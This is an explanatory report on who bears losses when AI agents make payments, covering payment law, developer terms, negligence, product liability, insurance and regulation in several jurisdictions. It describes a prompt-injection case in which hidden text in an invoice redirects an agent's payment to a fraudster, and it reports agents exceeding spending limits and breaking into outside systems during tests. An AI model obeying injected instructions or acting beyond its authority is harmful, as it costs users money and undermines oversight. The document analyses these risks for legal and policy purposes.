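Regulation E protects only consumers, so other rules apply when a business's agent pays suppliers. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that every state has adopted, governs wires and most commercial bank transfers. It lets a bank and its customer agree on a security procedure, such as a password and a code from a separate device. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the payment generally binds the customer, even if nobody at the business authorised it.

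The customer can avoid the loss by proving the order did not come from anyone it trusted with payments, or from anyone who got access through a source it controlled. A business that gave an agent its own banking credentials would struggle to prove this. Article 4A also generally lets the receiving bank rely on an account number, unless it knows the number and name belong to different people. An American firm whose agent sent money to a fraudster's account would therefore have little chance of recovering it from either bank.

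### The doctored invoice in the UK

British law gives small firms more protection, but it is unclear whether this extends to agents. RUSI describes a very small business whose agent settles routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster emails an invoice with hidden instructions to use new bank details, and the agent sends the money to that account. The owner has not clicked on anything or approved this payment.

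The firm could first claim that the payment was unauthorised. Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it, and the bank must promptly refund an unauthorised payment. The bank would reply that the owner knowingly gave the agent power to pay invoices of this size. The owner would answer that the permission covered paying the supplier and did not extend to paying anyone able to write instructions into an invoice.

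The owner has the stronger case if the agent was permitted to use only verified bank details, but the bank does if the agent could accept new details from an email. The regulations put the burden of proof on the bank, and a record that someone used the right credentials may not be enough to meet it. But the bank may never have seen the owner's instructions to the agent, and it will argue that a private limit can't undo consent given in the way the bank and customer had agreed.

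The second route is reimbursement for authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which a fraudster tricks someone into sending a bank transfer. Since October 2024, payment firms have had to reimburse eligible victims, including consumers, charities and microenterprises. When it began, the scheme capped reimbursement at £85,000 per claim, let banks deduct up to £100 and split the cost equally between the sending and receiving firms. On a £900 invoice, a successful claim would return at least £800.

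This firm is the right size to qualify for reimbursement, but the rules may not cover this kind of fraud. They define the scam as one in which the fraudster manipulates, deceives or persuades a "consumer" into paying, and RUSI finds no explanation of how this applies when the fraudster deceives software. Unlike the reimbursement rules, the Fraud Act 2006 extends to false statements made to a machine, so the fraudster has probably committed a crime under English law even though no human read the hidden text.

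The bank could therefore try to defeat the first claim by arguing that the agent's consent was the owner's, and the second by arguing that deceiving the agent did not deceive the owner. These arguments are hard to defend together. If the law treats the agent's decision to pay as the owner's, it should also treat a trick that produced the decision as one played on the owner. Regulators could settle the matter by extending the definition to systems that act for a customer.

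They would then have to decide how much care to expect from software. British banks check whether the name on a payment matches the account, and a payment to a fraudster would often produce a warning. A person who ignored the warning might, in a serious case, lose the right to reimbursement. If an agent ignored it, the bank could blame the owner for choosing that agent or setting it up badly. According to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026), the Financial Conduct Authority plans a framework covering delegated authority and accountability.

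### Authentication in the EU

EU law has no separate rules for agent payments. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Agentic Payments* (2026) places them under the current payment services directive, PSD2, and its standards for strong customer authentication. The payer must provide at least two independent proofs of identity, drawn from something the payer knows (such as a password), something the payer has (such as a phone) and a physical trait (such as a fingerprint). The payer must also know the amount and the recipient, as Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* explains in its account of similar British rules.

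According to the EBA, the EU's banking authority, this check applies when a payer opens an account online, starts an electronic payment or takes another remote action that carries a risk of fraud. The check is easy to apply to assisted shopping, because the runner can approve a $112 payment to a named shop with a fingerprint. It is harder to apply when an agent buys at night, because the runner may not yet know the shop or the price.

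Solicitors Journal suggests that the customer could authenticate once, when setting up the agent, which could then use a token based on that check. Customers can also put shops on a list of trusted recipients, after which payments to them may not need a new check. That would suit the runner's permission for three named shops but not open delegation. Payment firms may also skip the check for some low-risk purchases. These exceptions all depend on the payment firm's consent, so an agent can't rely on them.

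A shop can charge a saved card without a new check if the shop starts the payment, as it does with subscriptions. The industry calls this a merchant-initiated transaction (MIT). *An agent's purchase is not an MIT* (Berryman, 2026) argues that agents can't pay this way under the EU's planned Payment Services Regulation, because a customer who tells an agent to buy something has triggered the payment. The planned rule also requires the user to give permission to the shop, but users normally give it to the agent.

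In Berryman's reading, the remaining option is a standing permission given to the shop itself, usually with strong authentication at the start. This could favour shops' own agents over independent ones. A customer who lets Amazon charge a card when a price falls has given permission to the company that receives the money. An independent agent watching three shops for the same price cut would need a separate arrangement with each, or have to wake the runner.

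Authentication also affects who pays for fraud. Under PSD2, if the payer's bank did not require strong authentication, the payer generally bears no loss from an unauthorised payment unless the payer acted fraudulently. But a payment made without strong authentication may still be authorised. Osborne Clarke expects disputes over whether the user agreed to the particular recipient, amount and time, and whether a reliable record can prove it.

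The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* reports that the European Parliament's economic committee approved the new regulation by 45 votes to two, and that a final vote is provisionally scheduled for 14 December 2026. The main refund rules would probably start to apply between November 2028 and January 2029. Until then, PSD2 governs agents' purchases.

The regulation would give consumers a new right to a refund if a fraudster poses as their own bank or payment provider. Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026) explains that the consumer must report the fraud promptly to the provider and the police, and loses the right if the provider proves that the consumer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. The right would not apply in RUSI's example, because the fraudster posed as a supplier and the victim was a business. It also would not cover the runner's payment to a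 copycat shop, whether the fraudster fooled the runner or the agent.

A name check on bank transfers would do more against the doctored invoice. Euro-area providers have had to offer one for euro transfers since October 2025, and the regulation would extend it to all credit transfers. If a provider's failure to apply the check caused a defective payment, the provider would have to cover the loss. But the check protects the customer only if the agent stops when the names don't match. Customers bore about 85% of losses from credit transfer fraud in 2024, according to European figures cited in The Paypers' *What PSD3 and PSR change for fraud prevention*.

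### American Express's promise to cover agents' errors

American Express announced in April 2026 that it would protect cardholders from charges caused by an agent's error. This protection goes beyond the law, because it covers purchases that Regulation Z would probably treat as authorised. Kiplinger, a personal finance magazine, named American Express in November as the only card provider offering such protection. But the company's terms describe the cover as something it will provide "in the future", and ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked for* (2026) found the same wording in October.

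American Express' *The next generation of commerce* lists the conditions for a claim when an agent's purchase differs from the customer's authenticated instructions. The customer needs an eligible US credit card from the company. The agent must be registered, use the company's developer kit and send the company those instructions. The customer must first try to return the goods, where possible. An accepted claim covers the full price and other reasonable costs that the error caused.

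If the runner had approved one model of road shoe for up to $120, both the trail shoes and the $140 purchase should qualify for cover. A request for "the best" running shoes might not, because American Express may reject claims based on subjective or unverifiable instructions. Users who relied more on the agent's judgement would therefore have less protection. The cover would also probably not apply if the agent paid with a card saved at a shop and sent American Express no instructions.

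American Express also wants to stop errors before they cost anything. In October it published a framework called Intent Intelligence, which records the customer's instructions and issues a payment credential only after the customer approves them. Infobae's *Crean un sistema para frenar compras no autorizadas por humanos* (2026) gives the company's example of an agent that mistakenly orders from Adidas when the customer asked for white Nike shoes in size 9. The system is supposed to block that payment.

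ABC Money reported that the framework had no live integrations at the time. American Express also told TechCrunch, Infobae's source, that it had not yet seen a rise in disputes from agents' purchases. The promise therefore costs American Express little for now, and the company can change the terms at any time. Even so, promising to pay for errors that get through gives the company a reason to check instructions carefully.

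### Who should bear the loss

Banks agree more about the problem than about the remedy. In principles published in September 2026, six banks, including Bank of America and NatWest, criticised the "unclear and inefficient allocation of liability" and objected that dispute procedures leave out some of the companies involved, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026). The Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, wants to keep agents out of financial accounts for now because their resistance to prompt injection is "not nearly good enough", according to FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts*.

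Banks reasonably argue that an issuer that never sees the user's instructions can't easily detect a purchase that breaks the runner's limit. But the issuer can more easily notice an unusual recipient or a name that doesn't match the account, so its lack of information is a weaker excuse in the invoice case.

In November 2026 The Clearing House, a payments company owned by large banks, held a panel on such losses at its annual conference. A New York enforcement attorney argued there that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). The argument for this rule is that the developer designs the agent and can reduce its errors, while the customer can only set limits and hope the agent follows them. Hill's *NY Enforcer Flags Product Liability Risk For AI Agent Makers*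 (2026) reports a senior state enforcement attorney's warning that terms of service might not fully shield developers from users' lawsuits. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has also opposed exempting AI companies from liability, but a Treasury nominee declined in November to say who should pay for an agent's unauthorised transfer.

Nirav Kamdar, the technology chief of Amazon Pay, proposed a compromise at an Indian banking conference (reported in Lukka, 2026, *BFSI Summit*). The customer could be responsible for leaving safeguards or intentions out of the mandate, and the regulated company behind the agent could be responsible if the agent exceeded clear instructions. Under this rule, the company would pay for the $140 purchase, and the runner might have to pay for trail shoes after asking only for "running shoes". The rule gives customers a reason to be precise, but that is a lot to ask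 of people who use an agent to avoid working out every detail.

Consumer advocates have long wanted wider protection from payment fraud. The National Consumer Law Center, for example, has argued that Congress should extend the Electronic Fund Transfer Act to payments that fraudsters trick people into making. An extension that protected only deceived people would, like the British scheme, leave out payments made by deceived agents. For now, much of the advice to consumers is defensive. ConsumerAffairs' *Two banks warn AI shopping bots can be used by scammers* advises shoppers to keep the instructions they gave the agent, and cites the Federal Trade Commission's recommendation to use credit cards online. Kiplinger passes on a suggestion to give the agent a separate account with a limited balance, which caps the loss whoever is legally liable.

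The Consumer Bankers Association thinks that immediate changes to American law are unlikely and may be unnecessary. It suggests private rules that would bind developers, shops and banks, much as card network rules already bind banks and shops. Such rules could arrive faster than legislation and give every party a known procedure for disputes. But the companies that write them would decide how much of the loss consumers bear, and consumers are not represented in the network.

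## Claims against the developer

If the bank refuses a refund and the shop sent what the agent ordered, the runner may turn to the company that built the agent. Software can't own property or owe damages under American law, according to an analysis by the law firm Gamma Law summarised in PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026). Courts therefore have to attribute the agent's transactions to a user, a developer, an operator or some other legal person.

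| Claim | What the claimant must prove | How autonomy affects the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | The developer broke a promise and caused a loss | A vague request leaves it unclear what the developer promised to deliver |
| Negligence | The developer owed a duty of care, was careless and caused a foreseeable loss | The agent may act differently next time, so it is hard to show that a safeguard would have worked |
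| Product liability | A defect caused harm of a kind the law covers | One bad choice may be an ordinary error rather than a defect |
| Agency | The developer agreed to act for the user and broke a duty that came with the role | Discretion can help the claimant, because the developer's system makes the choices |
| Consumer protection | The developer misled consumers or treated them unfairly | It matters less, because the case concerns the company's conduct |

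### The terms of service

The user has a contract with the developer, so breach of contract is the obvious claim. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), which the company updated on the day it launched ChatGPT Wallet, make users responsible for the transactions that dots carry out for them. Users must also set appropriate limits, monitor their accounts and promptly report errors to the bank or payment provider. But Wells Fargo's terms treat the agent's transactions as authorised, which would send a customer who reported an error back to OpenAI.

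OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover consumers outside the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area, offer the service "as is" and exclude indirect losses. They cap OpenAI's total liability at $100 or what the user paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. For a user who has paid for a full year, the cap is $240 on the $20-a-month Plus plan and at least $1,200 on Pro. Either amount would cover a $119 pair of trail shoes, but not $5,000 sent to a fake travel agency. The runner would still have difficulty claiming for the shoes, because OpenAI never promised that a dot would choose well.

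The runner would have a better claim if a dot paid through Wallet without asking, because OpenAI tells customers that they must approve every Wallet purchase. But OpenAI could argue that this statement, made in its publicity, was never part of the contract, because the Terms of Use replace other agreements about the service, except for any service-specific terms.

Other developers limit their liability in similar ways. Perplexity caps its liability at $100 or six months' fees, whichever is greater, according to ConductAtlas' *Perplexity Terms of Service*. Users who break Perplexity's terms must cover the company's costs. Meta's general terms cap its liability at $100, according to ConductAtlas' *Meta Terms of Service*, though Muse may have its own terms. Google tells shoppers who use its agentic checkout that the merchant is solely responsible for setting the price and fulfilling the order.

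### Whether the caps would hold

California law governs OpenAI's consumer terms. Courts there usually enforce a cap on damages for an ordinary breach of contract, unless the term is unconscionable, which roughly means that it is very one-sided and the customer had no real chance to negotiate. They don't let a company use a contract to escape liability for fraud or deliberate harm, and the state's supreme court confirmed in 2025 that this rule applies to caps as well as complete exclusions of liability. The $240 cap would probably apply to a claim over an accidental error by a dot, but not to a claim that OpenAI had deliberately deceived its users.

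British consumers have more protection. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, a business must provide a service with reasonable care and skill. It can't exclude that duty or limit its liability to less than the price of the service, and any higher cap must be fair. Anything the business tells a customer about the service also becomes part of the contract if the customer relies on it, so a British user could probably enforce a promise that the agent will ask before every purchase.

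For small losses, the rules on disputes matter more than the cap. Under OpenAI's main consumer terms, users agree to arbitration unless they opt out within 30 days of opening an account, and they may bring claims only as individuals. They can still go to a small claims court, but few people would do that over a $119 loss. If 100,000 users each lost that much, their losses would total $11.9 million, but similar arbitration claims would proceed in batches of at most 50.

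A shop hasn't accepted these terms, so the cap doesn't limit its claim, but it usually has no contract with the developer to sue on. The merchant terms from OpenAI (2026) govern the product information that shops upload. IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* points out that Amazon's conditions of use apply to customers who deploy an agent rather than to the agent's developer. A shop could instead claim that the developer knowingly induced customers to break their contracts with the shop. It would have to prove that the developer knew of the shop's terms, meant to bring about the breach and caused a loss. Amazon could at least prove knowledge, because it told both Perplexity and Meta that it objected.

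### Negligence and *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

A developer can't easily defend a negligence claim by arguing that nobody could have predicted what the agent would do. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, but not the exact way it happens. Published cases of agents exceeding their instructions make an overspend foreseeable, even if no one could have predicted which order would go wrong.

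Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the AI itself caused the harm, according to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026). The company can still dispute causation or blame the user, and the law doesn't create a new right to sue.

Causation is harder for the claimant to prove. The runner would have to identify a safeguard that a careful developer would have used, such as a check on a new shop's web address, and show that it would probably have prevented the loss. Running the same request again may not reproduce the error, since models can behave inconsistently between attempts, as they did in Visa's benchmark. The developer usually holds the logs that could explain a particular purchase.

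Most bad purchases cause only financial loss, such as money spent on the wrong pair of shoes, and American and English courts rarely allow negligence claims for financial loss without injury or damage to property. There is an exception for careless statements on which someone reasonably relies, and a Canadian tribunal applied it to a chatbot in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024).

Jake Moffatt booked Air Canada flights after a grandmother's death. The airline's website chatbot said passengers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal rejected that argument, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded C$650.88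 in damages.

The decision comes from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia and doesn't bind other courts. It concerned a business whose own chatbot misinformed a customer, so it fits a shop whose AI assistant misstates the returns policy. It fits an independent shopping agent less well, because the developer isn't speaking for the shop. The closest case would be a dot that told the runner the shoes would arrive by Friday when the shop had promised only three to five days.

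OpenAI would then point out that its terms tell users not to rely on the output as their only source of truth. *Moffatt* doesn't settle whether that defence would work, because Air Canada also relied on its contract but never gave the tribunal the relevant part. Other courts are likely to follow the tribunal in rejecting the idea that a chatbot is a separate legal entity, since no common law court recognises software as a legal person.

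### Product liability in the United States

A user who is physically harmed could sue the developer in negligence or product liability without facing the restrictions on claims for purely financial loss. Suppose a user tells an agent about a peanut allergy, but the agent orders biscuits that contain peanuts, and the user eats one and needs hospital treatment.

The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, whose analysis PYMNTS summarises, expects claimants to allege defective design, missing safeguards or a failure to warn. For a design defect, many American courts require proof that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. As the alternative, the user could propose a fixed rule that checks ingredients against a stored allergy list before the agent orders. This argument is more persuasive than saying the model should have been smarter, because the rule would work the same way every time.

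Whether the agent is a product is less certain. American product liability law developed around physical goods, and courts have disagreed about whether it covers software. In 2025 a federal court in Florida let product claims proceed over the design of Character.AI, a chatbot app, but distinguished the app's design from the ideas expressed in its output. A shopping agent's failure to check ingredients looks more like a problem with design than with the ideas expressed.

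### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The EU's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) removes that uncertainty by expressly treating software as a product, including software that people use through the cloud. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and the older rules still govern earlier products. It is unclear how the date applies to an agent that its developer updates every few weeks.

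The claimant must prove a defect, damage and a link between them, but not that the developer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use it and whether it keeps learning after release. A developer therefore can't avoid liability merely because the agent changed after the sale.

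Under the Directive, a claimant with a plausible case can also ask the court to make the developer disclose relevant evidence, which could include the agent's logs. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume the defect or the causal link once the claimant has shown that it is likely. Developers can't use their terms of service to exclude or cap this liability.

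But only individuals can claim, and only for certain losses. The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes the defective product itself, property used only for work, data used for work and purely financial losses. The user with the peanut allergy could claim, as could someone whose agent deleted their family photos. The runner could not recover the price of the wrong shoes, nor could a user recover money their agent paid to a fraudster.

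The European Commission also proposed rules to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew them in 2025. Most claims over bad purchases therefore still fall under national contract and negligence law.

### The developer as the user's agent

Suppose the runner hired a human shopper with a $120 limit, and the shopper paid $140. The shopper would have broken a duty to follow instructions, and the runner could sue for the extra $20. Human agents must also act loyally, take care and account for the money they handle. If the runner isn't bound by the purchase because the shopper lacked authority, the shop can usually recover its loss from the shopper, who implicitly guaranteed that they had it.

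None of this works if the shopper is software. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as a tool of the person who uses it, so the program owes the runner no duty. Unless the duty falls on a person or company, the runner loses the claim for the $20 and the shop loses its guarantee.

The developer is a reasonable candidate because OpenAI runs dots on its own cloud computers and can change how they behave, whereas a toolmaker gives up control of a tool when it sells it. But an agency relationship requires both sides to agree that one will act for the other and under the other's control, and OpenAI's terms put responsibility on the user. Courts consider how a relationship works as well as its label, so the terms may not be decisive, but they make the runner's argument harder.

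*Mobley v. Workday* shows how a court can treat a software company as its customers' agent. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through the hiring platform Workday without success and alleged that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let him argue that Workday was the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated to it the task of rejecting candidates. She found that the software did more than apply the employers' criteria mechanically. She later allowed the age claims to proceed as a collective action.

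The legal agent in *Mobley* was Workday, not its software. The 2024 ruling decided only which claims Mobley could try to prove, and it relied on discrimination laws that count an employer's agents as employers. Those laws don't help a shopper whose AI agent bought the wrong shoes. Mobley also wasn't Workday's customer, whereas the shopper would be suing as the developer's customer.

The reasoning in *Mobley* could still influence other cases. A price tracker that buys a specific shoe at a set price applies the user's criteria by rote, so its developer looks like a toolmaker. With open delegation, the developer's system chooses the shop, the brand and the price. Under *Mobley*'s reasoning, the more discretion a developer gives its agent, the weaker its argument that it supplied only a tool. The Ninth Circuit's "tool" ruling for Perplexity supports that argument, but the court was interpreting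 an anti-hacking law, not deciding what Perplexity owed its users.

### Consumer protection and the "break loose" argument

Liability under consumer protection law depends on whether a company misled its customers or treated them unfairly, so a claimant often doesn't need to explain why the agent bought the wrong thing. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Requiring the user's approval before a purchase can help the developer, because a user who saw the wrong item and approved it could have avoided the loss.

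Only the FTC can enforce that Act, but many state laws give consumers similar claims. A misleading advertisement can support such a claim even if it is not part of the contract. For example, a developer would risk liability if it advertised that an agent never exceeds the user's budget while knowing that the agent sometimes does.

On 25 September 2026, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said he would resist describing AI agents as actors that "break loose" with "wills and desires of their own", according to The Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable for conduct*. He argued that audit trails had shown such systems carrying out their instructions, and suggested that the developers who gave those instructions would be liable.

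His argument fits the incidents he was discussing, in which agents got into outside computers during tests that developers had set up. It is harder to apply to shopping, where the user gives the instruction. Taken literally, it could make the runner responsible for the trail shoes. It also doesn't cover a tool that fails to follow instructions, such as an agent that pays $140 despite a $120 limit. In that case, comparing the agent to a tool suggests that the manufacturer is responsible.

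Ferguson has not called for new AI laws. *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that in April he told lawmakers the FTC should use its existing powers without becoming an overarching AI regulator. Two years earlier he had opposed the agency's action against Rytr, an AI writing tool that could produce fake reviews, because he thought it unfair to penalise a developer for what others might do with a general tool. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, concludes from the September remarks that companies will need detailed logs of who authorised a task and what limits applied. The FTC has also opened an investigation, reportedly covering agents' safety controls, into OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI evaluator METR.

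Another FTC proposal could matter more to shoppers. In a draft policy statement, the FTC says AI companies may deceive consumers if they distort a system's output for undisclosed ideological purposes. The same reasoning would cover an agent that claimed to look for the best deal but secretly favoured shops that paid its developer.

California brought a broader claim on 16 November 2026, when it sued OpenAI over incidents that included its agents' attack on the AI company Hugging Face. The state alleges unfair competition and public nuisance, and accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), it also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

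California wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The case could help decide when a developer's knowledge of failures makes its general assurances of safety misleading, though it isn't about purchases. The liability cap and the ban on class actions in OpenAI's terms bind users, not the state.

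### Strict liability

Under strict liability, a developer would pay for the harm its agent caused even if the developer had taken reasonable care. Small shopping losses illustrate how this differs from negligence. In the earlier example, the expected loss in return postage is $0.16 per purchase. A further check that halved the agent's error rate would save $0.08 per purchase.

If the check costs $0.05, a developer that omits it is negligent under the usual cost-benefit test, and a strictly liable developer would adopt it to save money. If it costs $0.10, neither rule gives the developer a reason to use it. Both rules therefore lead to the same precautions in this example. But under negligence users bear the remaining loss, while under strict liability the developer pays for it and can add that cost to the price.

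Strict liability has an advantage if courts can't tell which checks were available or what they cost. The developer knows far more about this than a user or a judge, and strict liability would give it a reason to look for better checks that a court wouldn't know to require. It would also discourage the developer from releasing an agent for tasks where the expected losses exceed the benefits.

The main difficulty is deciding what counts as the agent's error. Spending $140 against a $120 limit is clearly an error. But if the runner asked for "running shoes" and disliked the trail pair the agent bought, the parties would argue about what the request meant even under strict liability. Strict liability would also give the runner less reason to be precise, and careful users would help pay for careless ones through higher prices. Blycha and colleagues add that liability could discourage the use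 of agents altogether if companies had no practical way to manage or insure the risk.

A narrower rule would make the developer strictly liable when the agent breaches recorded limits on price, shop or product, but liable only for negligence in matters of judgement. Like the split that Amazon Pay's Nirav Kamdar proposed, this rule would reward users for being precise. It would also give developers a reason to enforce the limits in code. But developers might let users set fewer limits, since each one would add to their liability.

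Existing American law is unlikely to produce a strict liability rule on its own. Courts impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting, where a serious risk of physical harm remains even if everyone takes care. An ordinary purchase, such as a pair of shoes, doesn't create that kind of risk.

### What insurers cover and exclude

Ordinary business liability insurance covers injury and property damage, so it would not usually pay for a wrong order. It might cover the peanut allergy claim, but insurers have started to exclude AI from these policies. Verisk, which writes standard forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm from generative AI in January 2026.

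Professional liability (errors and omissions) insurance normally covers claims for customers' financial losses. In 2025 the insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" exclusion for this and some other policies that removes cover for almost any claim connected with the use or development of AI. Under such an exclusion, a travel company whose AI booking agent bought thousands of wrong tickets would have to pay the claims itself.

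Other insurers sell AI cover separately. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, for losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected. For example, it might pay if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. It might not pay for the mistakes of a shopping agent that had always got 2% of purchases wrong, because the agent would be performing as expected.

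Insurers worry most about many losses happening at once. Car accidents are largely independent, but a faulty update to a popular agent could cause a million wrong orders in a day. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times in 2025 that the industry could absorb a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company, but not thousands of simultaneous losses caused by one AI provider's mistake. Spending limits would help because they cap the loss on each account, so insurers know the maximum they have to price.

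## Supervision, records and money-laundering checks

Courts decide who pays after an agent has caused a loss, but regulators can act earlier. They can require a licence before an agent moves money, then check how firms control the agent. Most of the duties they enforce come from laws older than AI agents, and much of what they published about agents in 2026 is guidance on how those laws apply.

### Licences and oversight in the UK

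Meta launched Muse in the UK in late November 2026 without some of its American functions. According to Cyprus Mail's *UK financial watchdog warns tech firms over AI agents offering financial services* (2026), the British version can shop online, chase refunds and renew car insurance, but can't read bank balances or give personalised financial guidance. Meta wants to connect Muse to British banks after speaking to regulators and getting any licences it needs.

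Whether a developer needs a licence depends on what its agent does. On 24 November the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) warned that a company can't avoid authorisation by calling itself a technology provider, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard says a system that only stores card details or passes them to a shop may not need a licence, but one that initiates payments or holds the user's money may. An agent that enters the runner's card details at a checkout could therefore fall outside FCA supervision, while one that sends the same sum from the runner's bank account could need authorisation, even though the runner would notice little difference.

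The FCA expects the banks and payment firms it licenses to understand how much autonomy their agents have and to control the risks in real time, even if another company supplied the system. Firms should also prepare for customers who bring their own agents, including by deciding whether to accept payments from them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms* lists the possible penalties for breaking the underlying rules, from fines to prosecution. Those rules include the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to retail customers.

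The FCA's examples of good practice, published in October, create no new expectations, according to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026). But Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that the FCA has confirmed its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near misses. If a faulty update made thousands of agents order ten pairs of shoes instead of one, but the wallet's limits blocked the payments, that might be a near miss. The same article says that 80% of the 105 firms that fully answered a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people still made and carried out.

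Personal accountability is weaker in the part of the industry most likely to serve agents. The Senior Managers Regime makes named bank executives answerable for their areas, but it doesn't cover most payment and e-money firms. In its *Modernising payment services regulation consultation*, which closed on 6 October 2026, the UK Treasury asked whether managers of those firms should be more accountable and whether the rules on consent, authentication and liability need updating for agents.

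Consumer law covers any business that deals with consumers, whether or not it needs a financial licence. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces it, told businesses in March that they are responsible for an AI agent as they are for an employee, even if someone else built the agent. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) recommends testing and monitoring agents and fixing problems quickly. These recommendations are guidance, but breaching consumer law can cost a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

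The CMA also wants a "human in the loop". Its examples suggest this means that an experienced person regularly reviews what the agent has done. Requiring a person to check every purchase would make it unlawful to offer open delegation. In one example, the business behind an agent that finds deals for customers should disclose how much of the market it searched and any links with suppliers. A developer that searched only shops paying it commission would therefore have to tell the runner.

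Data protection law also applies already, but guidance specific to agents is not due until spring 2027, according to *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* (Malcolm, 2026), a blog post for the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator. For now, regulators are negotiating with developers one at a time. Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) reports that Meta amended Muse's consumer terms after talks with the CMA and agreed to voluntary monitoring by the ICO.

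### The EU's AI Act and resilience rules

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems used for hiring, education and assessing whether a person is creditworthy, but not ordinary shopping or payment agents. If the shop offered the runner instalments, the software that scored the runner's credit would normally be high-risk, while the agent that accepted the offer would not. The agent would become high-risk if its developer added a function that scored its users' credit.

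The EU has also postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products (Pala, 2026, *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*). Developers must still register a system that falls within a listed use even if they consider it exempt, according to *Digital Omnibus On AI* (De Smedt, 2026), a lawyer's summary of the deal behind the changes.

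The high-risk rules will require human oversight and automatic logs, which businesses using such systems must keep for at least six months. Developers of ordinary shopping agents have no such duties under the Act, but they must follow its ban on harmful manipulation and its rule that people should know when they are dealing with AI. The disclosure rule would matter if the runner's agent wrote to a human seller.

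The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has more effect on agent payments today. Since January 2025 it has required banks, payment firms and crypto companies in the EU to manage their technology risks, test their systems and keep a register of technology suppliers. They must also report major incidents, giving first notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major and within 24 hours of discovering it.

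If a bank builds a payment agent on another company's model, DORA treats that company as a supplier, and the bank's contract must cover matters such as security and termination. But Meta doesn't become the bank's supplier when a customer uses Muse to access their account. The bank would still have to keep its systems running if a million Muse agents logged in at once, but it would have no contract letting it inspect Muse or demand changes.

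### Singapore and the United States

Singapore has the most detailed official advice on agents. In January 2026 the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government's digital agency, published a voluntary governance framework for them. It advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and data, give each agent an identity, and require human approval at defined points, such as before a payment.

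The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, consulted until the end of January on AI guidelines for financial firms, which also cover agents. Under the proposals, firms would keep an inventory of their AI systems and apply stronger controls where the impact, complexity and reliance on AI were greater. A firm that ignores MAS guidelines doesn't commit an offence, but MAS can take this into account when it assesses the firm's risk. Payment licensing and money-laundering rules, however, are legally binding.

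The United States has no general federal law on AI agents that make transactions. The Bank Secrecy Act, the country's main anti-money-laundering law, applies to banks and money transmitters whether a person or a program starts a payment. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began an initiative on agent standards in February 2026, but companies do not have to follow the results.

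| Place | Binding now | Guidance or proposals |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Payment, consumer, data protection and money-laundering law; the FCA's Consumer Duty | CMA guidance on agents; FCA examples of good practice; possible payment reforms |
| EU | Payment and data protection law; DORA; some of the AI Act | High-risk duties, already law but not yet in force |
| Singapore | Payment licences; MAS rules on money laundering | IMDA's agent framework; MAS's AI guidelines |
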